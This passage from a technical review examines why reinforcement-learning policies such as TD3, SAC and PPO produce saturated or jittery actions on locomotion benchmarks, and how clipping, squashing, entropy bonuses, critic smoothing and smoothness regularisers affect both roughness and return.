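| Pendulum | 47.6 ± 10.6 | 43.9 ± 30.9 | 9.3 ± 1.1 | 9.3 ± 5.5 |
| LunarLander | 34.9 ± 1.4 | 37.9 ± 12.3 | 8.1 ± 0.8 | 11.4 ± 1.4 |
| Reacher | 4.56 ± 0.45 | 5.70 ± 0.98 | 5.99 ± 0.91 | 4.49 ± 0.43 |
| Ant | 2.73 ± 0.65 | 9.09 ± 1.90 | 6.53 ± 2.26 | 6.09 ± 1.19 |

On Ant, TD3 is rougher than SAC and PPO, although it has the lowest return (3088, against 3366 for SAC and 3735 for PPO). PPO and SAC have similar smoothness scores and returns, so this is a fairer test of PPO than the later Ant results. TD3's Sm is 39% higher than SAC's here but only 5% higher in Lee and colleagues' results, so the size of the gap depends on the implementation and perhaps on the version of Ant.

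DDPG seems to be by far the smoothest on Ant, but its return is only 225 ± 363 because it did not learn to walk. Lee and colleagues found an even clearer case on Gymnasium's Humanoid, where ordinary TD3 scored an Sm of 0.06 with a return of 309. Humanoid gives 5 points per step for staying up, so the policy was probably falling after about 60 steps, or one second. Lee and colleagues explain that the policy's actions were nearly constant and advise reading every smoothness score next to the return.

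Among these algorithms, the ordering of TD3 and SAC is the most consistent. TD3 is clearly rougher than SAC on Hopper, Walker2d, Pendulum and LunarLander. On Ant, TD3 is rougher in one set of results and about equal in two others. On Reacher, the two are about equal in every study that tested both.

PPO is not consistently smoother or rougher than SAC. It is rougher on Hopper and Walker2d, about equal on Ant at similar returns, and smoother on Reacher in both studies that compared them. Mysore and colleagues observed that PPO and SAC were relatively smooth and suspected that the algorithms' stochastic policies were the reason. Kwak and Hwang's later results complicate that explanation, because PPO and SAC both train stochastic policies but differ in smoothness by a factor of two on Hopper.

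An algorithm with a low score on one task can still jitter on another. Mysore and colleagues also built a one-dimensional task in which the action is added directly to the current position, so the ideal action equals the remaining distance to the goal. But TD3 learned something close to a switch between two commands and oscillated around the goal. The other algorithms they tested behaved similarly, even though the task had no legs, contact or noise.

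## How learning algorithms produce saturation and jitter

In Mysore and colleagues' one-dimensional task, the ideal policy is smooth, so the switching that TD3 learned must have come from training. Several parts of a learning algorithm could push actions towards their bounds or make them differ sharply between similar states. They include the function that maps Gaussian samples into the permitted range, the entropy bonus, the critic and the exploration noise. Changing one part at a time can show which ones matter.

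### Clipping

A normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 puts 32% of its samples outside the range from -1 to 1. Clipping moves each of these to the nearest bound, so a motor gets full torque in 32% of steps even though the policy's mean action is zero. If six motors are sampled independently, at least one is saturated in 90% of steps (1 − 0.683⁶). With a standard deviation of 0.5, the two figures fall to 5% and 24%.

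This kind of saturation disappears when a policy uses its mean action instead of a sample, unless the mean itself lies outside the action bounds. If the mean is far outside them, clipping turns nearly all samples into the same command. The return then barely depends on the mean's exact position, so the average update is close to zero and training does little to bring the mean back within bounds.

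Fujita and Maeda (2018) note in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* that training usually ignores clipping, and they give a less noisy update rule that accounts for it. *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution* (2021) argues that clipping also biases the updates, and recommends a distribution that produces no samples outside the range. Whether the updates are biased depends on how the objective is defined. If clipping is treated as part of the environment, the ordinary update is unbiased.

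He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, measured how much saturation comes from the policy's mean action and how much from the random spread around it. They used PPO with clipping to train a simulated body with 80 leg muscles to walk. Muscle commands run from 0 to 1, and 89% of them were within 0.05 of a bound, while 82% of the means lay outside the permitted range. They then recalculated the share of commands near a bound for the same states, and found 84% without the random spread and 78% with the spread but every mean moved to the centre. Either the means or the spread alone was therefore enough to produce heavy saturation.

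The slow response of muscles does not explain this, since removing it from the simulation made almost no difference. But when 14 motors replaced the muscles on the same skeleton, only about 9.5% of commands were within 0.05 of a bound. That margin is stricter for the motors because their range is twice as wide, but the gap is far too large for this to explain most of it.

### Squashing

*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced SAC, bounds actions with the hyperbolic tangent instead of clipping them. The policy draws u from a normal distribution and sends the action a = tanh(u). The tanh compresses large values of u into a narrow band near each bound, which multiplies the probability density there by 1/(1 − a²).

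For a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ (which here has nothing to do with the switching function), the logarithm of the action's density is

log p(a) = −u²/(2σ²) − log(1 − tanh²(u)) + constant

Its derivative with respect to u is −u/σ² + 2 tanh(u), so any peak or dip must satisfy

tanh(u) = u/(2σ²)

The equation tanh(u) = u/(2σ²) always has the solution u = 0. The curve tanh(u) has slope 1 at zero and flattens on either side, while the right-hand side is a straight line with slope 1/(2σ²). They meet again only if the line is less steep than the curve at zero, which requires σ to be above 1/√2, or about 0.71. Above this value, the density has a dip at zero and a peak on either side.

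The next table shows how the peaks move outwards as the spread grows. It also compares squashing and clipping by the share of actions with a size of at least 0.9.

| Standard deviation | Peaks after tanh | Size at least 0.9, tanh | Size at least 0.9, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.3% | 7% |
| 0.8 | ±0.74 | 7% | 26% |
| 1 | ±0.96 | 14% | 37% |
| 1.5 | ±0.9998 | 33% | 55% |
| 2 | ±1.0000 | 46% | 65% |

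For the same spread, squashing produces less saturation than clipping. The threshold for tanh also applies to the error function, which *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) uses to squash actions. This function turns a zero-mean normal distribution with σ = 1/√2 into a uniform one, and with a larger σ, the density rises all the way to the bounds.

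Squashing also shifts the most likely action when the mean is not zero. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, tanh maps the mean to 0.76, but the density of the squashed action peaks at about 0.90. *Rethinking Soft Actor-Critic in High-Dimensional Action Spaces* (2024) plots this case as an example of how tanh distorts SAC's distribution.

These peaks occur in the distribution of sampled actions. A policy with a mean of zero outputs zero when it stops sampling, however wide its distribution. The peaks can therefore explain rough control during training, but not the jitter that Lee and colleagues measured in SAC's mean actions.

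A trained SAC policy can still saturate heavily. *Beyond Distributions* (2025) found that 46.4% of one policy's samples fell where the slope of tanh is below 0.05, meaning actions beyond ±0.97. A zero-mean distribution would need a standard deviation of about 3 to do this, so the policy had either a very wide spread or means far from zero. This is a counterexample to Lee and colleagues' remark that squashed policies rarely reach the bounds.

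### Removing SAC's entropy bonus

*Striving for Simplicity and Performance in Off-Policy DRL* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compares SAC trained with and without its entropy bonus on Gym's Humanoid and Walker2d, using ten seeds. Without the bonus, SAC explored by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 before squashing.

On Humanoid, removing the bonus lowered the return substantially. Wang and colleagues plotted one representative action component for each task. With the bonus, the means before squashing on Humanoid stayed mostly between -1.5 and 1.5. Without it, most were well outside the range from -10 to 10, and the actions clustered at the two bounds. On Walker2d, the means stayed mostly between -1 and 1 with and without the bonus, and the returns were similar.

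When the mean is 10, adding or subtracting 0.3 as noise changes the squashed action by less than a hundred-millionth, so the policy stops exploring with that motor. The same noise around a mean of 1 moves the action between 0.60 and 0.86.

Wang and colleagues then limited the outputs directly, using an algorithm that resembles TD3 and has no entropy bonus. Whenever the average size of the outputs across all motors exceeds 1, the algorithm divides every output by that average. It matched SAC on five tasks, including Humanoid. Without the division, returns fluctuated widely and could drop sharply, particularly on Humanoid and HalfCheetah.

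This is good evidence that the huge outputs on Humanoid were a by-product of training rather than a way to earn more reward. It does not show that the best policy avoids extreme torques, because the limit applies only to the average, so one of the 17 motors can still have a large output. The experiment also provides no evidence about jitter.

SAC's bonus can hold the means down because it measures entropy after squashing. If the spread is small, the critic's slope g (the rise in estimated return per unit of action) balances the bonus where

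g(1 − a²) = 2αa

α is the weight of the bonus. The balance is at a = 0.90 when g is ten times α, and at a = 0.99 when g is a hundred times α. The bonus keeps outputs from growing without limit, but a steep critic can still bring the action very close to a bound.

### Entropy before and after squashing

PPO implementations often include an entropy bonus too, but they commonly measure entropy before they squash or clip the action. The entropy of a normal distribution is log σ plus a constant, so this bonus always rewards a larger spread and has no direct effect on the mean. Entropy measured after tanh falls when samples bunch up near a bound, so a bonus based on it pulls the mean inwards and stops rewarding extra spread at some point. For a mean of zero, that point is a standard deviation of about 0.87 before tanh, where 9% of actions have a size of 0.9 or more, close to the 10% of a uniform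 distribution.

He and colleagues tested how the entropy bonus affects saturation on the muscle-driven body. They replaced clipping with tanh and trained three versions that differed only in the entropy bonus, with three seeds each. The share of commands within 5% of a bound was 71% with entropy measured before squashing, 30% with no bonus and 19% with entropy measured after squashing.

An entropy bonus can thus increase or decrease saturation, depending on where the software measures entropy. This explains why removing the bonus reduced saturation here but increased it in Wang and colleagues' Humanoid experiment.

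It is less clear why measuring entropy before squashing also moved the means outwards, since the entropy bonus then does not act on them directly. One possible reason is that a policy with a large spread can produce a consistent command only by moving its mean well beyond a bound. With clipping, a mean two standard deviations beyond a bound produces that bound in 98% of samples. If random commands make the body fall, moving the mean outwards raises the return.

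He and colleagues used a separate implementation of PPO to train the Control Suite's dog to stand, and found the same ordering of the means. A direct penalty on the means placed them almost exactly where the entropy bonus after squashing did, but the two policies' returns differed by 129 points and their spreads by a factor of about 1.8. An entropy bonus therefore changes more than the position of the means.

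### Entropy that pushes actions outwards through the critic

SAC's critic predicts future entropy bonuses as well as rewards, so the bonus can also affect actions indirectly. The entropy of a continuous distribution is negative when the distribution is narrow. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Sigmoid-Bounded Entropy for Real-World Robot Learning*, argue that this negative entropy lowers the critic's estimate around the policy's usual actions and shifts the estimate's maximum towards the boundary. In their test, a lower entropy target led to more actions far from those in a demonstration. Such actions are not necessarily saturated, and the simulated benchmarks were manipulation tasks, so the effect is only a possibility for locomotion.

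Han and Sung (2021), in *A Max-Min Entropy Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, found a related effect in a maze with no rewards, where a policy maximises entropy by choosing every move equally often. SAC's critic instead learned higher values for places near the start, which appeared more often in the stored data, and the policy began to favour moves back towards them. The critic's values barely changed with the action when its targets contained no entropy term, and they changed more as the weight of that term increased. SAC eventually visited fewer places than a policy that moved at random.

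Exploration can fail for reasons other than saturation. In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) trained SAC on two tasks, a two-joint arm reaching for targets and an ant in a corridor, without periodically returning the body to its starting position. Both bodies often got stuck, the arm at a joint limit and the ant against a wall.

Farrahi and Mahmood tried penalising large actions in the reward and in the policy's training loss, testing six weights for each penalty. Neither penalty restored the performance they had measured with resets, so they concluded that saturation was probably not the main cause. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the critic network, did restore it on both simulated tasks. They suggest that the critic's estimates had varied too much between states, so the policy kept choosing a few highly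 rated actions for long periods. On Humanoid, however, limiting the outputs was enough. Large outputs can stop exploration, but a policy can also get stuck because the critic's estimates keep favouring the same direction.

### Following the critic to a bound

If the critic's estimate is still rising at the bound, the updates in TD3, D4PG and SAC keep increasing the network's output even though the action can hardly change. As with the switching function, even a small slope is enough to drive the policy to the bound, although it takes longer to get there.

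The critic's slope toward extreme actions may be correct, since these actions can be optimal when actions carry no penalty, but it can also be wrong. Suppose the true value of an action peaks at 0.3, but the stored data contain only actions between -0.2 and 0.2. A critic that extends the upward trend linearly will rate 1, the maximum, as the best action. Normally, the policy would then try larger actions, and the new data would correct the critic. But if the policy's output becomes so large that noise no longer changes the action, the critic gets little new data about intermediate torques.

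Tanh squashing weakens the push near a bound by multiplying the critic's slope by 1 − a², which is 0.19 when the action a is 0.9 and 0.02 when it is 0.99. To test the effect of this weakening, Shamass (2026), in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, added a second copy of the critic's slope at full strength. The task, a version of the double integrator, was to bring a cart to rest near a target as fast as possible. Bang-bang control is optimal for this task, and the return was minus the number of steps taken.

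| Algorithm | Return | Steps with action size at least 0.9 | Attempts that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC | -31.6 | 32% | 100% |
| SAC with the added slope | -195.5 | 99% | 2% |

An ideal bang-bang controller scored -30.3. The added slope pushed the actions to the bounds, but the policy no longer switched at the right time, so it almost never reached the target. Ordinary SAC scored within about 4% of the ideal controller while using far fewer extreme actions. Training can therefore produce extreme actions that earn no reward, or moderate actions where the optimum is extreme. Shamass used ten seeds, but the task has only one action component and no ground contact.

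Another way to handle bounds is to shrink updates when an output is near a bound and reverse them when it crosses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space* (2015) compared this method, called inverting gradients, with squashing the outputs and with blocking updates that would push an output past its bound. In simulated football, only inverting gradients learned robustly. It reached a running power of 98.8 out of 100 without getting stuck at the bound. Wang and colleagues also tried it without an entropy bonus, and it matched SAC's final performance, although it learned slowly at first on Humanoid.

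### Why a flat or noisy critic makes actions abrupt

Jitter requires the action to change quickly as the state changes. Let Q(s, a) be the critic's estimate for state s and action a, and let a*(s) be the action that maximises it. If a* lies inside the bounds, the slope with respect to the action is zero there:

Q_a(s, a*(s)) = 0

The subscript a means a derivative with respect to the action. This must remain true as the state changes, so the derivative of the whole expression with respect to s is also zero:

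Q_as + Q_aa · da*/ds = 0

Solving for the sensitivity of the action gives

da*/ds = −(Q_aa)⁻¹ · Q_as

Q_as is the rate at which the critic's slope with respect to the action changes with the state, and Q_aa is the curvature of the critic's estimate around its peak. With several motors, both are matrices. The best action changes abruptly if the slope varies rapidly between states or the peak is nearly flat.

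A policy can jitter widely while losing little return. Suppose the true value is −0.01a², so the best action is always zero, and the critic adds an error of 0.01·sin(ωs)·a, where ω sets how rapidly the error varies with the state. The error never exceeds 0.01, but the action that maximises the estimate is 0.5·sin(ωs), which swings between −0.5 and 0.5, half the permitted range. Each of these actions loses at most 0.0025 in value. Nooranbakht and colleagues suggest that critic values differ much more between states than between actions, which makes this kind of flat peak plausible.

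*The Local Optimality of Reinforcement Learning by Value Gradients* (2011) defines an action as saturated when it is at its bound and the critic's slope with respect to the action is not zero. A small change in the state does not move such an action, but if the slope changes sign, the action can jump to the other bound. A noisy critic whose slope is close to zero can therefore produce bang-bang jitter as well as small fluctuations.

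### Smoothing the critic

Lee and colleagues derived the sensitivity formula and tested it with PAVE (Policy-Aware Value-field Equalization), which adds three penalties to the critic's training and leaves the policy's training unchanged. The first penalizes changes in the critic's action slope when a little noise is added to the state, the second penalizes changes in that slope from one time step to the next, and the third penalizes flat peaks.

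The table shows TD3's results on the three walking and hopping tasks, before and after the penalties. A "proper peak" means the critic curves downwards in every action direction. A slope reversal means the slopes at two successive steps point in broadly opposite directions.

| Measure | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Q_as | 8831 → 934 | 1923 → 643 | 8067 → 5962 |
| Cases with a proper peak | 26% → 86% | 14% → 64% | 17% → 66% |
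| Slope reversals | 16.5% → 7.3% | 9.0% → 1.4% | 35.5% → 33.3% |
| Sm | 2.72 → 0.95 | 1.99 → 1.27 | 2.04 → 1.77 |

Smoothing only the critic made the policy smoother on all three tasks, and the same was true for SAC. Q_as and Sm both fell most on Hopper and least on Ant, which fits the theory. These results are the best causal evidence that the critic contributes to jitter.

The formula usually does not apply to ordinary TD3 because it requires the critic to have a proper peak, and the unmodified critics had one in only 14% to 26% of cases on these tasks. In the other cases, the critic is flat or curves upwards in at least one direction, so following its slope can move the action towards a bound or another peak.

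A rough critic also does not always produce a rough policy. On Hopper, Kwak and Hwang's method, which smooths the policy directly, lowered Sm from 2.72 to 1.99 even though the largest Q_as tripled to 27,627. This result suggests that the policy network's own response to its inputs also contributes to jitter, although Lee and colleagues call the critic the root cause.

The evidence on flat peaks is mixed. Lee and colleagues separately tried penalising the size of the critic's action slope, which tends to flatten the critic. As the theory predicts, Sm on Walker2d rose from 1.66 to 1.96 and then 2.28 when they increased the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1 and then 1. At a weight of 10, the policy stopped walking. But two tests of PAVE without its flat-peak penalty gave opposite results on Walker2d. The other two penalties together lowered Sm by 25% in one set of runs and raised it by 15% in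 another set on different hardware. Lee and colleagues take the second result as proof that the flat-peak penalty is essential, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the first result.

The critic might also help explain why TD3 is rougher than SAC on Hopper and Walker2d. TD3 follows the critic's slope at a single action, whereas SAC averages the slope over randomly sampled actions, which smooths out narrow peaks. Averaging over actions with a standard deviation of 0.2 removes about 90% of the height of a ripple in the critic with a wavelength of 0.6 along the action axis. Lee and colleagues' experiments do not isolate this difference.

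### Exploration noise and control frequency

The jitter that exploration noise causes during training need not remain in the final policy once the noise is switched off.

*Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues, 2022) compared independent Gaussian noise with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, which drifts gradually. In their example, a car has to swing back and forth to get out of a valley. The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.6, so its typical change between steps was 0.85 before clipping, compared with about 0.05 for the drifting noise. Driving the car with noise alone earned almost the same return with either type, but only training with the drifting noise produced policies that solved the task.

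The type of noise therefore affects what a policy learns. Hollenstein and colleagues also tested simulated hopping, walking and running, and found that the size of the noise mattered most and that reducing it during training usually helped. Their largest setting, a standard deviation of 1.7, puts 56% of the noise samples at a bound after clipping, which they compare to bang-bang control. But they measured return and the range of states visited, so these experiments do not show which noise produces a smoother final policy.

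A higher control frequency could make both problems worse. The effect of a single action on value shrinks roughly in proportion to the length of the control step, so it is about six times smaller at 125 Hz than at 20 Hz. If the critic's errors stay the same size, they influence the chosen action more. Independent noise also cancels out more quickly. In the earlier random-walk example, raising the frequency from 20 to 125 Hz would reduce the velocity spread from the coin flip from 0.50 to 0.20 m/s, which favours larger actions for exploration.

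TD3 is much rougher than SAC on Hopper and Walker2d, which run at 125 Hz, but not on Ant at 20 Hz in the same experiments. This is weak evidence that control frequency matters, because the bodies and rewards also differ. He and colleagues ran two versions of the same skeleton at 250 Hz, and only the muscle-driven one saturated heavily, so a high control frequency is not enough to cause saturation.

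### Tested and untested causes

The ablations give stronger evidence for the causes of saturation than for the causes of jitter. Changing the entropy bonus, the output limits or the strength of the critic's influence on the policy changed how often actions reached their bounds, and on Humanoid and the cart the extra saturation came with a lower return. Each result comes from only one or two tasks, and changing the entropy bonus made no difference on Walker2d, so the results do not generalise to all bodies.

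The only direct test of a cause of jitter smoothed the critic, and much of the jitter remained. Exploration noise and control frequency could plausibly affect jitter in the final policy, but neither effect has been tested. A direct test would train the same algorithm on the same body at several control frequencies, with independent and drifting noise, and measure the mean actions in units of physical time.

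## What happens to return when rough control is penalised

When Lee and colleagues smoothed TD3's critic, the policy's actions became smoother and its return rose by 8% on Hopper and Ant and by 15% on Walker2d. This suggests that rough control is not the best way to earn reward on these tasks.

If a smoother policy reliably achieves a higher return than a rough one under the same reward, the rough policy was not optimal. If the returns are equal, the roughness was unnecessary. A lower return is harder to interpret, because the task may need large or fast commands, or the penalty may have interfered with training.

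### Penalties in the reward

The most direct remedy is to penalise rough actions in the reward. Seyde and colleagues did this for Gaussian policies on the Control Suite's Walker and Quadruped, using a squared control penalty, an action-change penalty, or both. Along a Quadruped Run episode, the mean actions became smaller and changed less abruptly. But the penalties lowered the Quadruped's performance, as measured by the original reward. Seyde and colleagues mention no such loss for the Walker.

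Penalising rough control should be expected to lower return somewhat, because a policy that maximises reward minus a penalty cannot earn more of the original reward than one that maximises the original reward alone. The loss is small if many gaits earn nearly the same reward, and a running quadruped plausibly has fewer such gaits than a walking biped.

A penalty can also stop a policy from finding a gait, as in the sparse-reward experiments, where the Gaussian policies learned to keep still. In that case, we can't infer from the low return how much torque a finished gait needs.

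*Growing Q-Networks* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2024) handles exploration and control cost separately by changing the available actions during training. Its method, GQN, begins with only the two extreme actions, which incur the same control cost, so the penalty cannot discourage exploration. It later adds finer levels, which let the policy reduce its torques once it has learned to move. One version adds levels at fixed intervals, and another adds them when the return stops improving.

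The experiments subtracted c times the sum of the squared actions from each step's reward, with c = 0.1 or 0.5. This is a severe penalty for a body with many actuators. A humanoid that ran all 21 at full torque would lose 2.1 or 10.5 points per step, while the task reward is at most 1. With c = 0.5, its root-mean-square action has to stay below about 0.31 for it to score above zero.

GQN policies trained with a penalty had noticeably smoother actions than those trained without one, and lost little of the original reward. This comparison is the closest available substitute for an experiment that limits a policy to half torque, and it suggests that large torques are often unnecessary on these tasks. The comparison used only four seeds, and the published chart gives relative values instead of returns.

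Comparisons with other methods help explain why penalties had reduced return so much elsewhere. DecQN with two fixed action levels reached a lower final score than GQN, and DecQN with nine levels from the start explored less well. D4PG, which chooses from the whole continuous range, could not solve the humanoid tasks with the larger penalty. GQN could, so a good gait still existed under that penalty but was hard to find.

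Another approach is to adjust the penalty's weight during training. According to Seyde and colleagues, Bohez and colleagues automatically rebalanced the reward and the costs to reduce the harm that fixed penalties can do to exploration.

Coarse actions are less suitable when they set velocities instead of torques. On MetaWorld's simulated Sawyer arm, with a penalty weight of 0.5, GQN did poorly with only the two extreme actions and well once it had finer levels. A version that grew from 9 to 65 levels did better than a fixed grid of 9 and was competitive with D4PG on average. This is plausible because the body's mass no longer smooths out the switching. At 20 Hz, a velocity that alternates between 1 and -1 m/s moves a point back and forth over 50 mm, compared with about 0.6 mm for the unit mass under an alternating force.

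### Penalties on the policy itself

A smoothness regulariser leaves the reward unchanged and acts directly on the policy network during training. The best-known example is CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), which Mysore and colleagues introduced together with Sm. It has two losses:

L_T = ‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖

L_S = ‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄ₜ)‖

Here π(s) is the policy's action in state s, and the double bars denote the Euclidean distance between two actions. The temporal loss L_T compares the actions in successive states. The spatial loss L_S compares the action in the current state with the action in s̄ₜ, a copy of that state with a little random noise added. Training maximises J − λ_T·L_T − λ_S·L_S, where J is the algorithm's usual objective and λ_T and λ_S are weights.

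Unlike an action-change penalty in the reward, L_T does not require the state to include the previous action, because the software can evaluate the policy at both states. But neither loss distinguishes useful changes from useless ones.

In the earlier example of a flat critic, the best action swung between −0.5 and 0.5 as the state changed. Suppose training adds a penalty of 0.1 times the squared distance from the average action, which is zero here. The swing shrinks to about ±0.045. If the swing comes from an error in the critic, the largest loss of true value per action falls from 0.0025 to 0.00002. If the critic is right and the body needs the swing, the same penalty causes a loss of up to 0.002 per action. The policy receives identical updates in both cases, so they can be distinguished only by measuring the return.

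Kwak and Hwang changed both losses in their method, ASAP. For the spatial loss, they train a second output of the policy network to predict the next action from the current state, then pull the actual next action towards the prediction. This avoids inventing noisy states that the body might never reach. Their temporal loss comes from an earlier method, Grad-CAPS:

L_T = ‖(aₜ₊₁ − 2aₜ + aₜ₋₁) / (tanh(aₜ₊₁ − aₜ₋₁) + ε)‖²

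The numerator is zero for a command that rises or falls steadily, however fast. For a command that alternates between two values, aₜ₊₁ equals aₜ₋₁, and the denominator shrinks to the small constant ε. Even a tiny alternation can therefore incur a large penalty, while a single switch from 1 to −1 adds only about 4 at each of two steps. An ordinary squared action-change penalty is larger for the single switch than for the tiny alternation, as the artificial traces showed.

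Other methods build smoothness into the network through a Lipschitz limit, a bound K on how quickly its output can change with its input:

‖π(s) − π(s′)‖ ≤ K‖s − s′‖

With K = 2, the actions for two states that differ by 0.01 can differ by at most 0.02, and a motor command can go from −1 to 1 only if the state changes by at least 1. The limit therefore prevents sudden switches between neighbouring states, but it still allows saturation, since constant full torque satisfies it even with K = 0. It also allows abrupt commands when the state jumps, as velocities do when a foot lands.

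The LipsNet network divides its raw output by the size of that output's slope with respect to the state, then multiplies the result by a learned limit that can differ between states. An action-Jacobian penalty instead adds a term to the training loss that grows with the size of the action's slope with respect to the state.

### A comparison on eight tasks

Christmann and colleagues tested seven smoothing methods with PPO, training nine seeds for each method and task. They recommend combining LipsNet with L2C2. L2C2 is a regulariser that resembles CAPS's spatial loss, but it also smooths the value network and chooses its nearby states according to how far the body moves in one step. The table compares the combination with ordinary PPO in simulation. The last three tasks use a four-legged robot.

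| Task | Return, ordinary PPO | Return, LipsNet + L2C2 | Change in Sm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | -944 ± 57 | -870 ± 172 | -17% |
| Reacher | -6.05 ± 0.46 | -6.27 ± 0.44 | -44% |
| LunarLander | 170 ± 49 | -281 ± 72 | -85% |
| Ant | 833 ± 110 | 1684 ± 415 | -55% |
| ShadowHand (turning a cube) | 5025 ± 460 | 4913 ± 305 | -14% |
| Motion imitation | 697 ± 19 | 678 ± 33 | -24% |
| Velocity tracking | 5.98 ± 0.05 | 5.83 ± 0.13 | -35% |
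| Handstand | 3.37 ± 0.10 | 3.45 ± 0.05 | -28% |

Christmann and colleagues report that this combination makes control 26.8% smoother on average and lowers return by at most 2.8%. They excluded Ant and LunarLander from that average because results varied a lot between methods. Including both would raise the average reduction in Sm to about 38%, but the largest drop in return would then be on LunarLander, where the spacecraft no longer learned to land.

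The results for the four-legged robot are more useful here because those policies trained for at least 150 million steps. Smoothing lowered the return slightly on two of the tasks and raised it slightly on the third. Kwak and Hwang found something similar for the four-legged ANYmal on rough ground, where ASAP reduced Sm by 18% and the return fell from 16.7 to 16.1, well within the spread. On these tasks, moderate smoothing reduced the return little, if at all.

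Smoothness alone is a poor guide to which method worked. Local SN, which rescales the weights of the network's last layer, produced the smoothest policies on ShadowHand. Their Sm was 0.09, compared with 1.82 for ordinary PPO, but their return was only 166.

### LunarLander

Several groups have tried to smooth control in LunarLander, so although it is not a locomotion task, it is a good test of whether a loss of return comes from the task or from the settings.

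Three groups trained PPO there with and without CAPS. Their returns without CAPS were almost the same, but the effect of adding it differed between groups.

| Study | PPO | PPO with CAPS | Change in Sm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mysore and colleagues | 169 ± 57 | 141 ± 23 | -12% |
| Christmann and colleagues | 170 ± 49 | -117 ± 43 | -65% |
| Kwak and Hwang | 173 ± 100 | 187 ± 104 | -20% |

The loss was severe only where CAPS had removed most of the roughness. Landing does not need rough control, however, because TD3's return rose when most of its roughness was removed. Ko and colleagues reduced its Sm by 83%, about as much as LipsNet with L2C2 did for PPO, and the return rose from 206 to 266. Lee and colleagues reduced it by 70% by smoothing the critic, and the return rose from 228 to 265.

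A smooth landing is therefore possible, and the collapse came from how PPO trained under those penalties. Christmann and colleagues suspect that the policy settled on smooth actions before it had learned the task, and they suggest tuning the penalty weights further and scheduling them better. This would be the same failure as when a policy learns to keep still under a control cost.

The pendulum is a milder case. In Mysore and colleagues' experiments, CAPS reduced TD3's Sm by 87% but lowered its return from -153 to -173, because the agents took longer to reach the goal. Lee and colleagues reduced TD3's Sm by 78% with almost no change in return (-169 before and -168 after).

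### Ant

Ant is the task on which smoothing most often raised the return. In Mysore and colleagues' experiments, CAPS raised the mean return on Ant by 25% for SAC and TD3 and by 14% for PPO. Returns varied widely among the 11 agents trained with each algorithm, and each gain is less than twice its standard error, but chance is a less likely explanation because all three algorithms improved.

Kwak and Hwang's ASAP raised PPO's return from 1434 to 2574 and SAC's from 4239 to 4966. Christmann and colleagues report a proportionally larger increase, from 833 to 1684, but their policies were still early in training, so the increase shows faster learning and is only weak evidence about the best gait.

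Ant's large control cost may explain part of the benefit. If a policy's torque on all eight motors alternates between 0.3 above and 0.3 below a useful value, the control cost rises by 360 points per episode. If the torque alternates by 0.5, the cost rises by 1000 points. Removing jitter of this size would account for gains like those above even if the ant ran no faster. None of these studies reports the control cost separately, so this is a guess, but it would be easy to check.

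Smoother actions cannot be the whole explanation for higher returns. When Lee and colleagues trained TD3 with CAPS, the return rose from 4299 to 4624, but Sm also rose slightly, from 2.04 to 2.14. When Ko and colleagues ran the same combination, the return rose from 4749 to 5370 and Sm hardly changed. A smoothness regulariser may improve training without making the final actions smoother, or these may just be differences between seeds.

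### Hopper and Walker2d

Hopper and Walker2d have almost no control cost, so smoother actions can raise returns only by improving the gait or the training. In Kwak and Hwang's PPO results, return and smoothness are only loosely related.

| Regulariser, PPO | Hopper return | Hopper Sm | Walker2d return | Walker2d Sm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2902 ± 929 | 1.71 | 2654 ± 1127 | 1.76 |
| CAPS | 2362 ± 981 | 0.28 | 2179 ± 1154 | 0.57 |
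| L2C2 | 2345 ± 1048 | 1.34 | 2014 ± 1102 | 1.69 |
| Grad-CAPS | 2737 ± 901 | 0.19 | 1967 ± 1189 | 0.34 |
| ASAP | 2691 ± 1004 | 0.18 | 3128 ± 1045 | 0.35 |

On Walker2d, Grad-CAPS and ASAP reached almost the same Sm, but their returns differed by more than 1100 points. L2C2 barely reduced Sm and still lost 640 points. On Hopper, L2C2 removed far less roughness than Grad-CAPS but lost more return. These results don't fit the idea that return depends on fast commands, because the methods that removed the most of them should then have lost the most return.

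On Hopper, the Grad-CAPS temporal loss without the spatial loss did better than any regulariser in the table. The return was 2963 and Sm was 0.24, so PPO's measured roughness fell by 86% with no loss of return. On Walker2d, the same loss reduced Sm by 69%, with a return of 2659.

Kwak and Hwang also smoothed SAC policies that had already finished training. They trained a separate network on stored data to predict each policy's next actions, then fine-tuned the policy towards those predictions. On Hopper, Sm fell by 17% and return went from 3330 to 3478. On Walker2d, Sm fell by 14% and return went from 4467 to 4419. Both changes in return were small compared with the spread, so at least some of the jitter was unnecessary. A change in early exploration cannot explain this result, because the policies could already hop and walk.

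TD3's control started out rougher, and two groups tested it with nearly the same code. The next table gives mean returns over five seeds, with Sm in brackets. PAVE is Lee and colleagues' method of smoothing the critic.

| Regulariser, TD3 | Hopper, Lee and colleagues | Hopper, Ko and colleagues | Walker2d, Lee and colleagues | Walker2d, Ko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3056 (2.72) | 3604 (3.06) | 4834 (1.99) | 4596 (1.94) |
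| CAPS | 3609 (1.92) | 2928 (1.73) | 4913 (1.60) | 5032 (1.87) |
| Grad-CAPS | 3317 (1.64) | 3371 (1.29) | 4788 (1.37) | 5046 (1.41) |
| ASAP | 3229 (1.99) | 2581 (1.87) | 4740 (1.62) | 4880 (1.62) |
| PAVE | 3305 (0.95) | 3328 (1.02) | 5563 (1.27) | 4996 (1.99) |

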